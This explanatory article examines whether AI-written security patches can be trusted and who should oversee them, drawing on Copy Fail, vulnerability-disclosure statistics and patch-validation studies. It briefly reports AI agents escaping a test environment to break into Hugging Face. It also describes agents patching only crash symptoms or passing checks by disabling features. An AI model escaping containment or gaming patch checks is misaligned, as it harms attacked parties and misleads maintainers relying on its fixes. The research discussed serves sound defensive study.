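# Can AI-generated security fixes be trusted, and should people stay responsible for overseeing them?

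## What are AI-generated security fixes, and what is in dispute?

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker can use, for instance to steal data or take over a machine. A patch, or fix, is a code change meant to remove the flaw. An AI-generated security fix is a patch that an AI model wrote, usually while working as a coding agent, which reads a codebase, runs commands, edits files and tests its changes with little step-by-step direction. *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026), a study of AI's part in published security fixes, lists Copilot, Devin, Claude Code, Cursor and Codex among the tools that now contribute code on GitHub, a site where developers share software. These tools contribute through pull requests, which are proposed changes submitted for review.

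Writing fixes is one part of AI-driven security work, which also includes finding flaws, sorting security alerts and responding to attacks. The dispute is over how far anyone can rely on the results and what people still have to do themselves.

### The life of a vulnerability

Copy Fail, a flaw in the kernel (the core) of the Linux operating system, went through the whole cycle in the spring of 2026. It let any ordinary user take full control of a machine, and it affected nearly every version of Linux shipped since 2017. Its CVE number, the identifier given to a publicly listed vulnerability, is CVE-2026-31431.

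The discovery of Copy Fail began when Taeyang Lee, a researcher at the security firm Theori, suspected that the kernel's cryptography code might mishandle the copies of files that the kernel keeps in memory. Given that observation in a prompt of a few sentences, Theori's AI code scanner ran for about an hour and ranked Copy Fail as its most severe finding (Im, 2026, *Copy Fail*). Other discoveries need less guidance. The AI company Anthropic set its model Claude Opus 4.6 to work on the part of the Firefox browser that runs JavaScript, and the model reported a serious memory flaw after twenty minutes.

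Someone then has to convince the people who own the code that the vulnerability is real. The usual evidence is a proof of concept (PoC), an input or small program that triggers the vulnerability. AI systems now write these too. In the Firefox case, one Anthropic researcher reproduced the flaw on a separate virtual machine and two colleagues confirmed it before they filed a report with Mozilla, which develops Firefox. Many reporters check less carefully. GitHub's security team received so many unproven, AI-assisted reports that it began to require a working PoC with each one, according to Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (2026). The kernel's security team sorts the reports it receives and brings in the right maintainer, the person responsible for the affected software. In a mailing-list exchange archived as Openwall's *Precise disclosure contents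 for copyfail* (2026), a recipient of the Copy Fail report could not remember whether it had come with a PoC, noting that it had arrived "hundreds, if not thousands, of reports ago".

Diagnosis means finding the root cause, the faulty logic that makes the vulnerability possible. It may lie far from the place where the program crashes. Copy Fail grew out of changes made years apart:

- In 2011 developers added a routine that used its caller's output memory as scratch paper, which was harmless at the time.
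- In 2015 they let ordinary programs pass cached file pages to this family of routines. A separate change that year sent the scratch writes past the end of the proper output.
- In 2017 an optimisation merged input and output memory, and the stray writes could now land in the cached copy of a file that the user had no right to alter.

Im notes that each step was reasonable by itself, but nobody connected them. An AI system can propose a diagnosis, often as a draft patch. Anthropic attached a draft patch to its Firefox report to help Mozilla locate the cause. Claude wrote the patch, and the reporting team checked it.

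The Copy Fail patch removed the 2017 optimisation, so input and output no longer shared memory. Developers had proposed and reviewed patches by March 25, two days after Theori's report. The Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* now requires an assistant that finds a bug to also write a fix, build it and confirm that it works. People still write many patches. Mozilla fixed hundreds of flaws that AI had found in Firefox, and its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) credits more than 100 people with contributing code to the effort.

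Testing a patch means checking that the vulnerability is gone and that the software still works. To check that the vulnerability is gone, developers commonly rerun the PoC, though a patch can stop that attack and leave others open. They also run regression tests written before the fix, which check that the software still behaves as it did. Anthropic built tools that run both checks automatically and return the results to the agent, which can then try again. The company considers passing both checks the minimum for a plausible patch and does not promise that such a patch is ready to merge.

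The maintainer makes that decision at review. Under the kernel's rules, an AI agent may not add the "Signed-off-by" tag that a contributor uses to certify a change, or send anything to the project. A person must review the code, sign it and submit it.

Releasing and installing a patch can be slow. The Copy Fail patch entered the main version of the kernel on April 1. Each Linux distribution (a packaged version of the system, such as Ubuntu) then had to add it to its own releases. Theori published the flaw on April 29, together with a working attack program. CyberScoop reported that the major distributions had already issued patches by then, while Tom's Hardware reported that some had no fix because nobody had warned them. One contributor said that older long-term versions of the kernel had not yet received the patch, which may explain part of the difference.

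Administrators still had to install it. On May 6, UW–Madison's *Copy Fail Vulnerability (CVE-2026-31431)* (2026) advised those at the university to install it within three days. Companies often take longer because a patch can break things. For example, a stricter input check may reject data that the program used to accept. Help Net Security's *What the AI patch gap means for enterprise security* (2026) puts the common testing time for ordinary software packages at two to six weeks.

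Until the patch is in place, an organisation depends on its security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches its systems, to notice attacks. Monitoring software sends the team a stream of alerts, and the team decides which show a real attack and which a harmless event. This is called alert triage. For example, a login from abroad at three in the morning may come from a thief or an employee on holiday. *The solution to the AI safety crisis is more AI* (Bomey and Sabin, 2026) reports that companies increasingly use AI to detect threats as well as to patch.

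### Three meanings of "AI-created problem"

People on both sides talk about AI repairing problems that AI created, and they do not always mean the same problems.

Sometimes they mean flaws in code that AI wrote. Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar*, a public tracker, had linked 78 CVEs to AI coding tools by March 24, 2026. One of them, in a program called MyTube, let someone who had not logged in gain administrator rights by registering a passkey. The tracker attributes that flaw to code written with Claude Code. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* explains that the researchers start from the fix, trace back to the change that introduced the flaw, and look there for an AI tool's signature. Many tools leave no signature, so the count is a minimum. The project's founder, Hanqing Zhao, estimates that the true number is five to ten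 times what the tracker detects. A tool can also help fix a flaw it introduced. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) describes a flaw that GitHub Copilot introduced into a project called hysteria2 and that a later Copilot-assisted change removed.

In other cases, AI finds vulnerabilities faster than they are repaired. Help Net Security reported that over about nine weeks in the spring of 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found 1,596 verified vulnerabilities in open-source projects, roughly 25 a day, while credited repairs averaged about one and a half a day. AI need not have written any of the faulty code. Copy Fail, for example, had been in the kernel for almost nine years. AI created the backlog and the risk that attackers will use similar tools to find the same flaws before anyone repairs them.

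The phrase can also refer to AI systems that misbehave, such as the OpenAI agents that escaped a testing environment in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A patch can close the vulnerability that such agents used, but it doesn't address what led them to look for one.

"Let AI fix it" can mean three different things. For the backlog, it means faster patching. For AI-written code, it means trusting a tool to correct a kind of mistake that it also makes. For misbehaving agents, it means having one AI system watch another. Evidence that the first works is not evidence that the other two do.

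### What "a human in the loop" can mean

Calls for human oversight are just as vague. They may mean that a person approves each action before it happens, as under the kernel's sign-off rule. They may mean that a person watches the system work and can stop or redirect it. Mozilla's engineers did this in their early experiments, when they followed the bug-hunting agent live in a terminal window and adjusted its instructions. Or they may mean that a person sets policy and audits the results afterwards. For example, a company might let an agent merge any patch to low-risk code if the patch passes its tests, and have an engineer inspect a sample every month, though customers may have been running a bad patch for weeks before the engineer finds it.

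The label "human in the loop" covers all of these. *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025) applies it even to delayed review, and shows how easily descriptions of a system leave the human out. The company behind XBOW, an AI system that topped a leaderboard for finding vulnerabilities, advertised that it "requires no human input", although the company's security team had reviewed the reports before submission. The label is less informative than knowing when the person acts, what they see, and whether they can still prevent the harm.

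A person with full power to refuse a fix may still not use that power well because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and discount evidence against it. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites work by Ji and colleagues in which developers skipped critical review of AI-written code and rated it more secure than human-written code, despite evidence to the contrary.

Being responsible for a result is also different from having checked it. A signature on a patch identifies who is responsible if the patch fails, but doesn't prove that the signer read the code. *AI-generated code, AI-generated findings, and the verification bottleneck*, an essay from the security consultancy SRLabs, cites a 2026 survey by the software company Sonar in which 96% of developers did not fully trust AI-generated code to work correctly, yet only 48% said they always checked it before committing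 it. People can also check a result without being responsible for acting on it. Six outside firms examined the Mythos findings before maintainers received them, but the maintainers were still responsible for repairing the software.

### The two positions

One side argues that only more AI can keep up, because attackers and rogue agents already move faster than people can respond on their own. This side also argues that AI finds flaws faster than people can repair them, so requiring a person to work through every step guarantees that known holes stay open. The executives and researchers whom Bomey and Sabin interviewed want AI to help build guardrails, secure systems, and investigate and stop agents that go wrong. Few of them would remove people altogether. Bomey and Sabin add that humans will still have to set priorities and goals, which in practice moves people from approving each change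 towards policy and audit.

The other side holds that accountable people must find the root cause and verify the fix, mainly because a patch can look finished when it is not. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, security researchers at the password-manager company 1Password, tested two leading models on six complex vulnerabilities, including Copy Fail. Their paper, *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, concludes that AI patching requires oversight from skilled engineers who know the codebase. SRLabs wants sensitive changes to go to a reviewer who can explain them without relying on the tool's output. *Why AI Security Tools Still Need Your Engineers*, from the newsletter Tech Trenches, says that the model that raised a finding cannot also approve it, and that the finding "needs a name on it". This side does not reject AI either, and Mierczuk and colleagues call language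 models a powerful tool for repairing security flaws at scale.

Since both sides would use AI and both would keep people somewhere, the disagreement comes down to matters that evidence can address.

- Do the fixes work? Researchers can give AI systems real vulnerabilities and test whether the patches remove the root cause without breaking anything. Their results already conflict. Wheeler, in *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*, a guide for developers, sets out a dispute in which much turns on whether blocking one known attack counts as a repair.
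- Can AI check them? If a second system reliably rejects bad patches, the shortage of human reviewers matters much less. If it shares the first system's blind spots, its approval adds little.
- Do human checks catch errors? The case for human oversight assumes that they do, and automation bias is a reason to measure it.
- Who answers for failure? Laws, contracts and project rules assign responsibility, and anyone can compare what they prescribe with who bears the cost when a faulty fix does harm.

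## Why do some hold that only more AI can manage the risks of AI?

On September 26, 2026, Axios reported that researchers were investigating tens of thousands of AI security incidents, although companies had disclosed only dozens. Three days later, Bomey and Sabin summarized the solution industry executives and researchers favored: "More AI is the surest solution to an emerging AI security crisis".

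The AI executives who hold this view argue that people writing rules for an AI agent can't foresee every route it might take to its goal, so they want AI to help. One of them compared policing a powerful model to keeping a teenager from sneaking out at night. A parent can forbid using the doors, the garage and the windows, but would hardly think to forbid building a bulldozer and driving it through a wall. The comparison explains why people need help, but it gives no reason to expect that a second AI system would think of the bulldozer.

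Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, had just announced an open-source platform for monitoring AI agents and potentially quarantining them. "We all need to hope that it's an engineering problem", he told CNBC, because otherwise it can't be solved. His argument is a reason to try monitoring, but it doesn't show whether monitoring works. Nvidia also has a commercial interest in this approach, because running security agents alongside ordinary ones creates new computing work, as noted by Brad Gastwirth, a market analyst whom Bomey and Sabin quote.

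The break-in at Hugging Face shows why defenders want AI tools despite the risks. The company used a Chinese AI model to assess the attack because the safeguards on American models, meant to stop attackers, also hindered the victim.

In *The Defender's Window*, OpenAI's Greg Brockman makes the case from a defender's point of view. He asked ChatGPT to assess his simple personal website, which had little to attack. It found 13 weaknesses in about 15 minutes and fixed them over the next hour. Many were probably harmless alone, but he could imagine an attacker combining them with others. No human expert would have spent an afternoon on such a site.

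The wider case is that attackers move fast, unfinished repairs are piling up, human approval means little when given in bulk, and delay does harm. These four points concern vulnerabilities more than misbehaving agents, though the industry uses the same slogan for both.

### Attackers at machine speed

OpenAI gives its strongest security models only to defenders it has vetted. Brockman warns that other companies' open-weight models, which anyone can download, are only a few months behind. Defenders therefore have a short head start to find and fix flaws in their systems.

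Attackers can also learn from the fixes. When an open-source project publishes a patch, anyone can compare the old code with the new, find the flaw, and attack people who have not yet updated. In November 2026, Laurente-Ticong's *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits* reported that Google had uncovered an AI framework designed to do this. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) had already concluded that AI was measurably changing the pace at which flaws are found and exploited. Francis deSouza, chief operating officer of Google Cloud, concludes that managing vulnerabilities at human speed is no longer viable for large companies, according to Help Net Security's *Google AI Threat Defense targets attackers using AI to find flaws faster* (2026).

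But writing patches faster removes only part of the delay. In *Stronger with every update* (2026), Google's Chrome team puts the time to triage, fix, test and release at one to two days. The update then takes effect only when the user restarts the browser, and this wait can add significantly to the risk. Google is testing twice-weekly security releases and working on a way to update most of the browser while it runs. These measures would help whether a person or an AI wrote the patch.

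Attackers also exploit some flaws before a fix is available. Google's security firm Mandiant found that the average time from a fix's release to exploitation had fallen to minus seven days, SecurityBrief US reported. Faster repair cannot protect anyone from a flaw that only the attacker knows about, so this figure supports AI that finds flaws more than AI that repairs them.

TechTrenches' *AI Finds the Holes* objects that finding flaws gives defenders no advantage, since attackers can run the same models on the same code and find the same flaws. An attacker can then spend as long as it takes on one flaw, while the defender has to deal with all of them. The head start that Brockman describes partly answers this objection, but it helps only if defenders repair what they find before it runs out.

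### More findings than repairs

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026 so that about 50 organisations could search important software with Claude Mythos Preview before attackers had similar models. The company also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. By May 22, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had logged 23,019 suspected vulnerabilities and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Six outside security firms, with a little help from Anthropic, had assessed 1,752 of those. They confirmed 1,587 as real but only 1,094 as high or critical, so the model was usually right that a flaw existed but less reliable in judging its severity. Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75.

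Anthropic expected more patches to come, because most maintainers were still within the customary 90 days. It also knew that its count missed some patches released without an announcement. But it called the low number a sign of a real problem, and some maintainers had asked it to slow down.

In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier thought there was "something fishy about the data" and objected that Anthropic was asking for trust while withholding the details. Anthropic now publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of each finding, so outsiders can check the details against it once they are public.

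Other programmes publish totals too. OpenAI funds Patch the Planet, in which engineers from the security firm Trail of Bits take AI-generated findings and patches to open-source projects. Trail of Bits' *From the maintainers* gives a running count. Patch the Planet is part of a larger OpenAI effort called Daybreak, which also includes the code scanner Codex Security. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) reports the scanner's results. The table compares these figures with Chrome's and the latest from Anthropic's (2026) dashboard.

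| Programme | Findings | Fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's open-source scans, to November 2, 2026 | 37,966 candidates; outside firms reviewed 6,376 and confirmed 6,009; maintainers of 680 projects received 5,087 reports | 629 patched |
| Patch the Planet, running total | 2,055 issues in 72 codebases | 679 patches written, 472 of them merged |
| Codex Security, March to June 2026 | No total given for 30,000 codebases | People marked over 70,000 findings as fixed; software judged over 500,000 to be fixed |
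| Chrome versions 149 and 150 | No total given | 1,072 security bugs fixed |

Anthropic's backlog of reports without a known patch has grown from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500. In May, the company's dashboard showed 1,596 reports and 97 patches, as Coopersmith noted in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (2026). Over the next five months or so, Anthropic sent maintainers about 21 new reports a day, while they patched about three flaws a day. The comparison is rough because Anthropic removed many duplicates from the November totals. Still, the 90 days have long passed for everything reported by May, and most of those reports would remain open even if all 629 patches recorded by November had gone to them.

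Maintainers have merged fixes for 23% of Patch the Planet's issues, compared with 12% of Anthropic's reports. The two groups of maintainers differ, because Patch the Planet's projects applied for help and each gets an engineer for a week. Still, the gap suggests that maintainers fix more when someone brings them a checked patch. Here too, issues are being found faster than they are fixed. OpenAI's *Daybreak* gives a lower, presumably earlier count than the table. Between the two counts, the engineers added 170 issues and maintainers merged 14 more patches.

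The figures from the programme's first week should be read with similar care. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) counts 64 pull requests and 51 issues across 19 projects. Maintainers had already merged 37 of the pull requests, but many of the 64 added tests, scanning tools or features rather than fixing a vulnerability. People also wrote some of the fixes. The maintainers of aiohttp, a networking library, wrote and merged eight within hours of receiving the private reports.

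Companies that own the code can move much faster. Chrome's 1,072 fixes exceed the total for its previous 23 versions. AI now drafts fixes for most of Chrome's vulnerabilities. A second agent criticises the drafts, others write tests, and a developer reviews the result. Anthropic's business customers patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks with Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic attributes this speed to businesses fixing their own code, whereas open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers. These results are good evidence that AI can speed up repair where a paid team has the authority to make changes. Volunteer projects often lack such a team, even if they have AI to write patches.

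Codex Security's count of half a million fixed findings is the hardest number to interpret, because OpenAI does not explain how its software decides that a finding is fixed. A warning can disappear because someone repaired the flaw, or because they deleted or rewrote the code for another reason. The count of 70,000 findings that people marked as fixed is more reliable, although neither number measures how good the fixes were.

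GitHub makes the boldest claim about repair rates. In Help Net Security's *GitHub Agentic Autofix*, Marcelo Oliveira, a vice-president at the company, said that customers using its Autofix tool fixed their security backlogs at four times the rate of a human-only baseline. He gave no sample size or method for this figure. It also comes from the previous version of the tool, which only suggested fixes to developers, so it is little evidence of how well the newer agent works. When asked which measure he would trust, Oliveira chose a fall in high-risk exposure over the speed of closing alerts, but the fourfold figure does not measure exposure.

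### Approval without reading

People may stay in the review process and still contribute nothing if they have too much to review. Thoughtworks, a software consultancy, argues that a reviewer who checks ten outputs a day can read closely and push back, while one who faces 100,000 "approves whatever arrives". These numbers are only an illustration, but smaller ones can also overwhelm a reviewer. Help Net Security asked Oliveira about a case in which an agent opens 2,000 pull requests overnight. At 15 minutes each, one engineer would need 500 hours to read them, or about three months of full-time work.

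By March 2026, Google's Chrome team had received more bug reports than in the whole of 2025. A person used to spend from 5 to more than 30 minutes on each report. Software now filters out spam and duplicates, reruns the proof of concept, estimates the severity and assigns the bug to someone. Keverenge, in *Google praised AI for finding bugs* (2026), reported that Google had temporarily stopped taking product vulnerability reports through its open-source bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding flaws, after a surge of automated and often invalid submissions. Brockman writes that AI triages almost all initial security alerts at OpenAI before a person sees them.

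Approval can also be empty when reviewers don't understand what they are approving, even if they have few fixes to check. Brockman admits that he was only vaguely familiar with many of the settings ChatGPT changed on his website and would not have known offhand how to configure them. He had plenty of time to check 13 fixes, but may not have known enough to spot a bad one.

The argument shows that mass approval by people is worth little. Showing that AI should approve patches instead would require separate evidence that a second model rejects bad ones. Thoughtworks itself does not conclude that AI should take over approval. It calls human oversight essential but objects to relying on it as the only control.

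People can also partly control how many items reach a reviewer. Oliveira points out that the agent does not have to send all 2,000 pull requests at once, since customers can group the fixes and set the pace. Trail of Bits found that even simple AI tools remove duplicate reports well. Judging severity is harder because models rate everything as critical unless told otherwise. However, written security guidance from one cryptography project cut the false positives dramatically. Using AI in this way reduces the number of items people have to read, which gives them a better chance of getting through them.

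### The price of waiting

Attackers can exploit a flaw while a patch is under review. If a careful patch needs two more weeks, a rougher one released today may protect users during that time. Google's *Combating AI-driven threats* (2026) describes how the company tries to make fast patching safer in its own systems. It runs patching workflows around the clock, keeps human review, and automatically reverses patches that degrade a service. Quick reversal limits the harm from some mistakes, but it works best for visible failures. A patch that fails to fix the flaw may not cause the slowdown or crash needed to trigger a reversal.

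Whether a quick patch is worth the risk depends on the flaw. TechTrenches cites a finding by the security firm VulnCheck that attackers used only about 1% of the vulnerabilities listed in 2025. At that rate, they would use about ten flaws in a backlog of 1,000. If 2% of hurried patches broke something (a made-up figure), a company that patched all 1,000 flaws would suffer 20 failures to prevent attacks on those ten. It might still choose to patch them all, because a break-in can do far more damage than an outage and nobody knows in advance which ten flaws attackers will use. AI tools may also increase the share of flaws that attackers use. The case for speed is strongest when attackers are already using a flaw in a system they can reach, and Oliveira recommends ranking repairs by this kind of evidence.

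According to ODSC's *AI-Assisted Patching Lessons From Google’s Project Fortify*, a rough patch that stops the known attack may also block legitimate requests, replacing the company's security problem with an outage.

A public patch that blocks only one route to a flaw may be worse than no patch. Attackers can study the change with tools like the one Google found, learn where the weakness is and look for another way in. Meanwhile, the developers have closed the report and users believe they are safe.

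### Is human review a principle or a stage?

Companies that say people cannot keep up still have people check their AI's work before it reaches the code it is meant to protect. Mandiant's researchers write that manual review of source code "can't keep pace with AI". Their own AI bug finder has produced tens of thousands of findings in ten months, yet a consultant tries to reproduce the attack for every confirmed finding and discards those that fail, according to Help Net Security's *Google’s AI security agents found 100+ critical software vulnerabilities* (2026). In Patch the Planet, Trail of Bits engineers reviewed every security issue before a maintainer saw it. TechTrenches treats such arrangements as an admission that the tools don't work without a human checker.

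The need for human review may reflect only the limits of current tools. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) justifies the engineers' review by the large number of false positives that models produce, a reason that weakens as the models improve. Outside firms already confirm 94% of the Anthropic findings they review, although Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) notes that this share includes duplicates and real bugs that maintainers will not fix.

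CodeMender, an AI agent from Google DeepMind, now writes patches for OSS-Fuzz, a free Google service that feeds unusual inputs to open-source programs until something breaks. The agent investigates several possible explanations of a crash in parallel before it writes a fix. The system then checks that the patched program compiles, no longer crashes and still passes its functionality tests. Google engineers also review each patch, but only "as a temporary measure during this beta phase", write Kilian and Ingram in *From Finding to Fixing* (2026).

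AI already makes some changes without human review. At Google Cloud, code fixes that pass automated checks go to a human reviewer, SecurityBrief UK reports. But when a live system's settings drift from the company's security standard, AI agents start correcting them automatically, according to Google Cloud. One likely reason is that a written standard defines the right setting, while there is seldom such a clear answer for a code fix.

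Brockman recommends a gradual version of the same shift. A company would first let an agent review old alerts while a person makes every decision, and would later let it close narrowly defined false alarms by itself. He would keep human review for "consequential changes" but does not define the term, so fewer changes could require review as confidence grows.

Many of Anthropic's reports already reach maintainers without an expert check. Of the 1,596 vulnerabilities it had disclosed by May, Anthropic had sent 1,129 directly to maintainers, at their request, without further assessment. By November, it had sent 3,225 of 5,087 directly. Anthropic says independent human review is the step that limits how fast it can disclose vulnerabilities, so it has a strong incentive to skip that review.

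The owner's right to refuse a patch looks more like a principle. OpenAI leaves maintainers in control of what goes into their projects, and Google withholds its OSS-Fuzz patches from projects that restrict AI-written code. The commercial version of CodeMender changes nothing in a repository without manual approval, according to Help Net Security's *Google gives developers an AI bug hunter that also writes patches* (2026). These rules are based on who owns the code, so they would make sense even if the patches were excellent. But they do not guarantee that anyone has examined a patch before maintainers receive it. If Google's engineers stop reviewing OSS-Fuzz patches, maintainers will still make the final decision, but they will also have to do any checks the engineers used to do that automated tests cannot.

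## What separates repairing a cause from hiding a symptom?

A patch can stop an attack without removing the vulnerability because a program often crashes long after the mistake that caused the crash. One part of the program produces a bad value, other parts pass it along, and eventually some code uses it and reads memory that it shouldn't. The proof of concept follows one such path. If a programmer fixes only the symptom by adding a check just before the crash, the proof of concept stops working, but the program still produces bad values, which may reach other code. To repair the root cause, the programmer has to change the code that produces the bad value.

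AI agents often start from evidence that leads them to where the program crashed. Developers find many memory errors with a sanitizer, a tool that stops a program when it misuses memory and lists the functions that were running at the time. This list, the crash stack, is a useful clue, but it may omit the function that contains the mistake, because that function may have finished long before the crash. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PATCHBENCH*, looked at 92 vulnerabilities that developers had fixed outside the crash stack. In 64% of them, OpenAI's Codex agent, running GPT-5.6 Sol, passed the PoC with a patch to a function on the crash stack. Some of those patches may be sound, since a flaw can have more than one good repair, but it seems that the agent often patched where the program failed without tracing the failure back to its cause. Mierczuk and colleagues saw something similar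 in their six harder cases, where models added fragile checks that passed the tests but missed the root cause.

### A wrong constant in mruby

mruby is a compact version of the Ruby programming language. Its vulnerability CVE-2022-1276 could make the program read memory outside the proper bounds. Shen and colleagues trace the flaw through two parts of the software: a compiler, which translates Ruby code into simple instructions called bytecode, and a virtual machine, which runs the bytecode.

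The compiler and the virtual machine rely on a convention for passing arguments, the values that a program supplies when it calls a function. The compiler passes each argument separately unless there are 15 or more, in which case it packs them into an array (a list) and passes the array. The virtual machine uses the number of arguments to determine which method the compiler used.

The convention breaks down when a program replaces part of a string using a large number of arguments:

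1. Suppose the program supplies 13 ordinary arguments and a keyword argument, which it passes by name. The keyword argument and the new value for the string take up two more places, which makes 15.
2. The compiler should therefore start packing at 13 ordinary arguments. But the line that decides whether to pack compares the number with 14, so the compiler passes all 15 values separately.
3. The virtual machine counts 15 arguments and treats the first one as the location of a packed array.
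4. That argument is really something else, such as a number. The virtual machine looks for an array in the wrong part of memory, and the program crashes.

The sanitizer reports a failure in the virtual machine. It cannot show the compiler's mistake, because the compiler had finished running before the crash.

mruby's developers corrected the condition in the compiler, so that it packs the arguments when it should. The AI agent left the compiler alone and added a check to the virtual machine, at the point of the crash. Before the code unpacks the array, it now checks that the first argument really is one. In the PoC it isn't, so the program no longer crashes there.

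The agent's patch protects only one of several routines that read arguments, so a program that makes a similar assignment to part of an array instead of a string still reads out of bounds.

Replacing part of a string can also still go wrong, but now without a crash. Suppose the first of the 15 separate arguments is a valid array with three items. It passes the new check, and the virtual machine unpacks it as if it held all the arguments. The function then uses those three items, ignores the other 14 arguments, and gives the user a wrong answer with no error message.

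Adding the same check to every routine would not solve this second problem. When the virtual machine receives 15 arguments and the first is an array, it cannot distinguish an array packed by the compiler from one supplied by the programmer. Solving the problem requires making the compiler and the virtual machine follow the same convention again, and the developers made the simplest change that does this.

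### A rejected call in PHP

In the programming language PHP, the function `range()` builds a list of values between two endpoints. For example, `range(1, 5)` gives the whole numbers from 1 to 5, and `range('a', 'e')` gives the letters from a to e. Bug GH-13094 could crash it. *Patch Validation in Automated Vulnerability Repair* (Yu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) presents the faulty code and two ways to patch it.

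PHP gives each data type an internal number. A decimal number is type 5, a string is type 6 and an array is type 7. When at least one endpoint was type 6 or higher, the faulty version of `range()` added the two type numbers to determine whether to produce characters or numbers. It treated both endpoints as numbers if the sum was below 12 and as strings otherwise.

This shortcut works for two strings, whose type codes add up to 12 (6 + 6). But the endpoints in `range(9.9, [])` are a decimal number and an empty array, whose codes also add up to 12 (5 + 7), so PHP tries to read 9.9 as a string and crashes.

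The developers replaced the sum with a direct test. If either type is below 6, at least one endpoint is not a string, and `range()` treats the endpoints as numbers. The other patch, of the kind automated repair tools generate, keeps the faulty sum and adds a check just before PHP reads the strings. The check reports an error unless both endpoints are strings.

Both patches stop the crash and pass PHP's existing suite of about 18,700 tests. They differ on `range(9.9, '0')`, where the second endpoint is a zero written as text. PHP is supposed to convert the text to a number and return the ten numbers from 9.9 down to 0.9. It does this with the developers' patch, but with the other patch it reports that the first endpoint must be a string.

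According to the title of the developers' test, this call crashed PHP. It should have been safe by the type numbers given above, because a decimal number and a string add up to only 11. The function must therefore have given the text '0' a higher number than other strings, presumably 7. So the faulty sum affected an ordinary, legitimate call as well as the strange one with an empty array.

The second PHP patch is much safer than the agent's patch for mruby. It checks both endpoints right before the dangerous code, so only strings can get through. Attackers can no longer exploit the flaw, but some users can't use the function as intended. Someone who cares only about blocking the attack could reasonably accept this patch, but a maintainer who has promised users that mixed endpoints work could not.

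### A ladder of checks

Developers and researchers can test a patch in several ways, listed here roughly from least to most demanding. A developer's test is one that the project's developers added with their fix.

| Check | Question it answers | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Build | Does the patched program still compile? | Whether the flaw is gone or the program works |
| Single PoC | Does the known attack still work? | Whether other inputs reach the same flaw |
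| Regression tests | Does the software still pass the tests it passed before? | Whether behaviour that no test covers has changed |
| Many crashing inputs | Do related attacks still work? | Attacks that nobody generated, and wrong answers that cause no crash |
| Developer's test | Does the software do what its developers intended on inputs close to the bug? | Whether it behaves correctly in cases the developers did not write down |
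| Comparison on harmless inputs | Does the software behave as it does with a trusted fix? | Differences on inputs that nobody tried, and mistakes in the trusted fix |

Even the PoC check requires care. Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, run each PoC ten times because some flaws depend on timing and do not cause a crash on every run. They also count only crashes linked to the vulnerability, since a repaired program may correctly stop with an error when it receives invalid input. An agent can still pass by disabling the feature that contains the flaw or rejecting the exact input used in the PoC.

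Regression tests catch some of these tricks, but only when a test already uses the affected feature. The tests are often weakest near a vulnerability, because thorough tests of the faulty code would probably have exposed the bug sooner.

Shen and colleagues get many crashing inputs by fuzzing, which means bombarding a program with unusual inputs, as OSS-Fuzz does. Fuzzing could expose the array assignment that the agent's mruby patch left unfixed, if the fuzzer happened to produce an input containing one. It would not expose the wrong answers, because the program gives them without crashing.

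A developer's test usually starts from the PoC and adds a check for the correct result. The test for the PHP bug, for instance, lists all ten numbers that `range(9.9, '0')` should return. Other tests check the program's state partway through a run. According to Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (2026), the newest model Le and colleagues tried stopped the crash about 90% of the time but passed the developers' tests only about 61%.

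A patch that passes a developer's test may still be flawed. Yu and colleagues compared the patches that passed with the developers' own and found that over 70% were equivalent in behaviour. The rest had other weaknesses, such as needless complexity or poor performance. A patch can also fail the test without being insecure, as the PHP example shows. Sometimes the failure has nothing to do with the patch. In one case that Le and colleagues describe, an agent wrote a correct fix, but the grading software recorded a failure because a test the agent had added clashed with the developers' test file.

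The comparison on harmless inputs comes closest to testing whether the software still works. Shen and colleagues run the same inputs through the agent's version and a version with a trusted fix, then compare the results. They also require the sanitizer to report no errors and the agent's version to pass every working test from the trusted version. With a suitable input, the comparison would reveal the wrong answers in mruby.

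A comparison with a trusted fix is only as reliable as that fix, and human developers also sometimes hide a symptom instead of repairing its cause. When Shen and colleagues examined the developers' patches by hand, they found that some changes labelled as security fixes had not removed the root cause, and they dropped those cases.

Researchers can use the two most demanding checks because they work with old bugs that someone has already fixed. A maintainer who receives an AI-written patch for a new vulnerability has no developer's test and no trusted version to compare it with. The maintainer can build the software, rerun the PoC and the existing tests, and generate more crashing inputs. To go further, someone has to decide what the program should do with inputs near the bug (for example, whether PHP should convert '0' to a number) and write a test for that behavior.

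### The LiteLLM patch

LiteLLM is an open-source program that companies use to connect their systems to AI models from different providers. It stores the access keys for those providers, which makes it an attractive target. On June 8, 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) confirmed that attackers were using a flaw in LiteLLM, CVE-2026-42271, and it gave federal civilian agencies two weeks to deal with it.

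The flaw was in a LiteLLM feature for connecting AI models to outside tools. Users could test a connection before saving it, and their request could include a command to start the tool. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)* (2026) explains that LiteLLM ran whatever command it received. LiteLLM checked that the user had a valid key but not what that user was allowed to do, so someone with the lowest level of access could run commands on the server.

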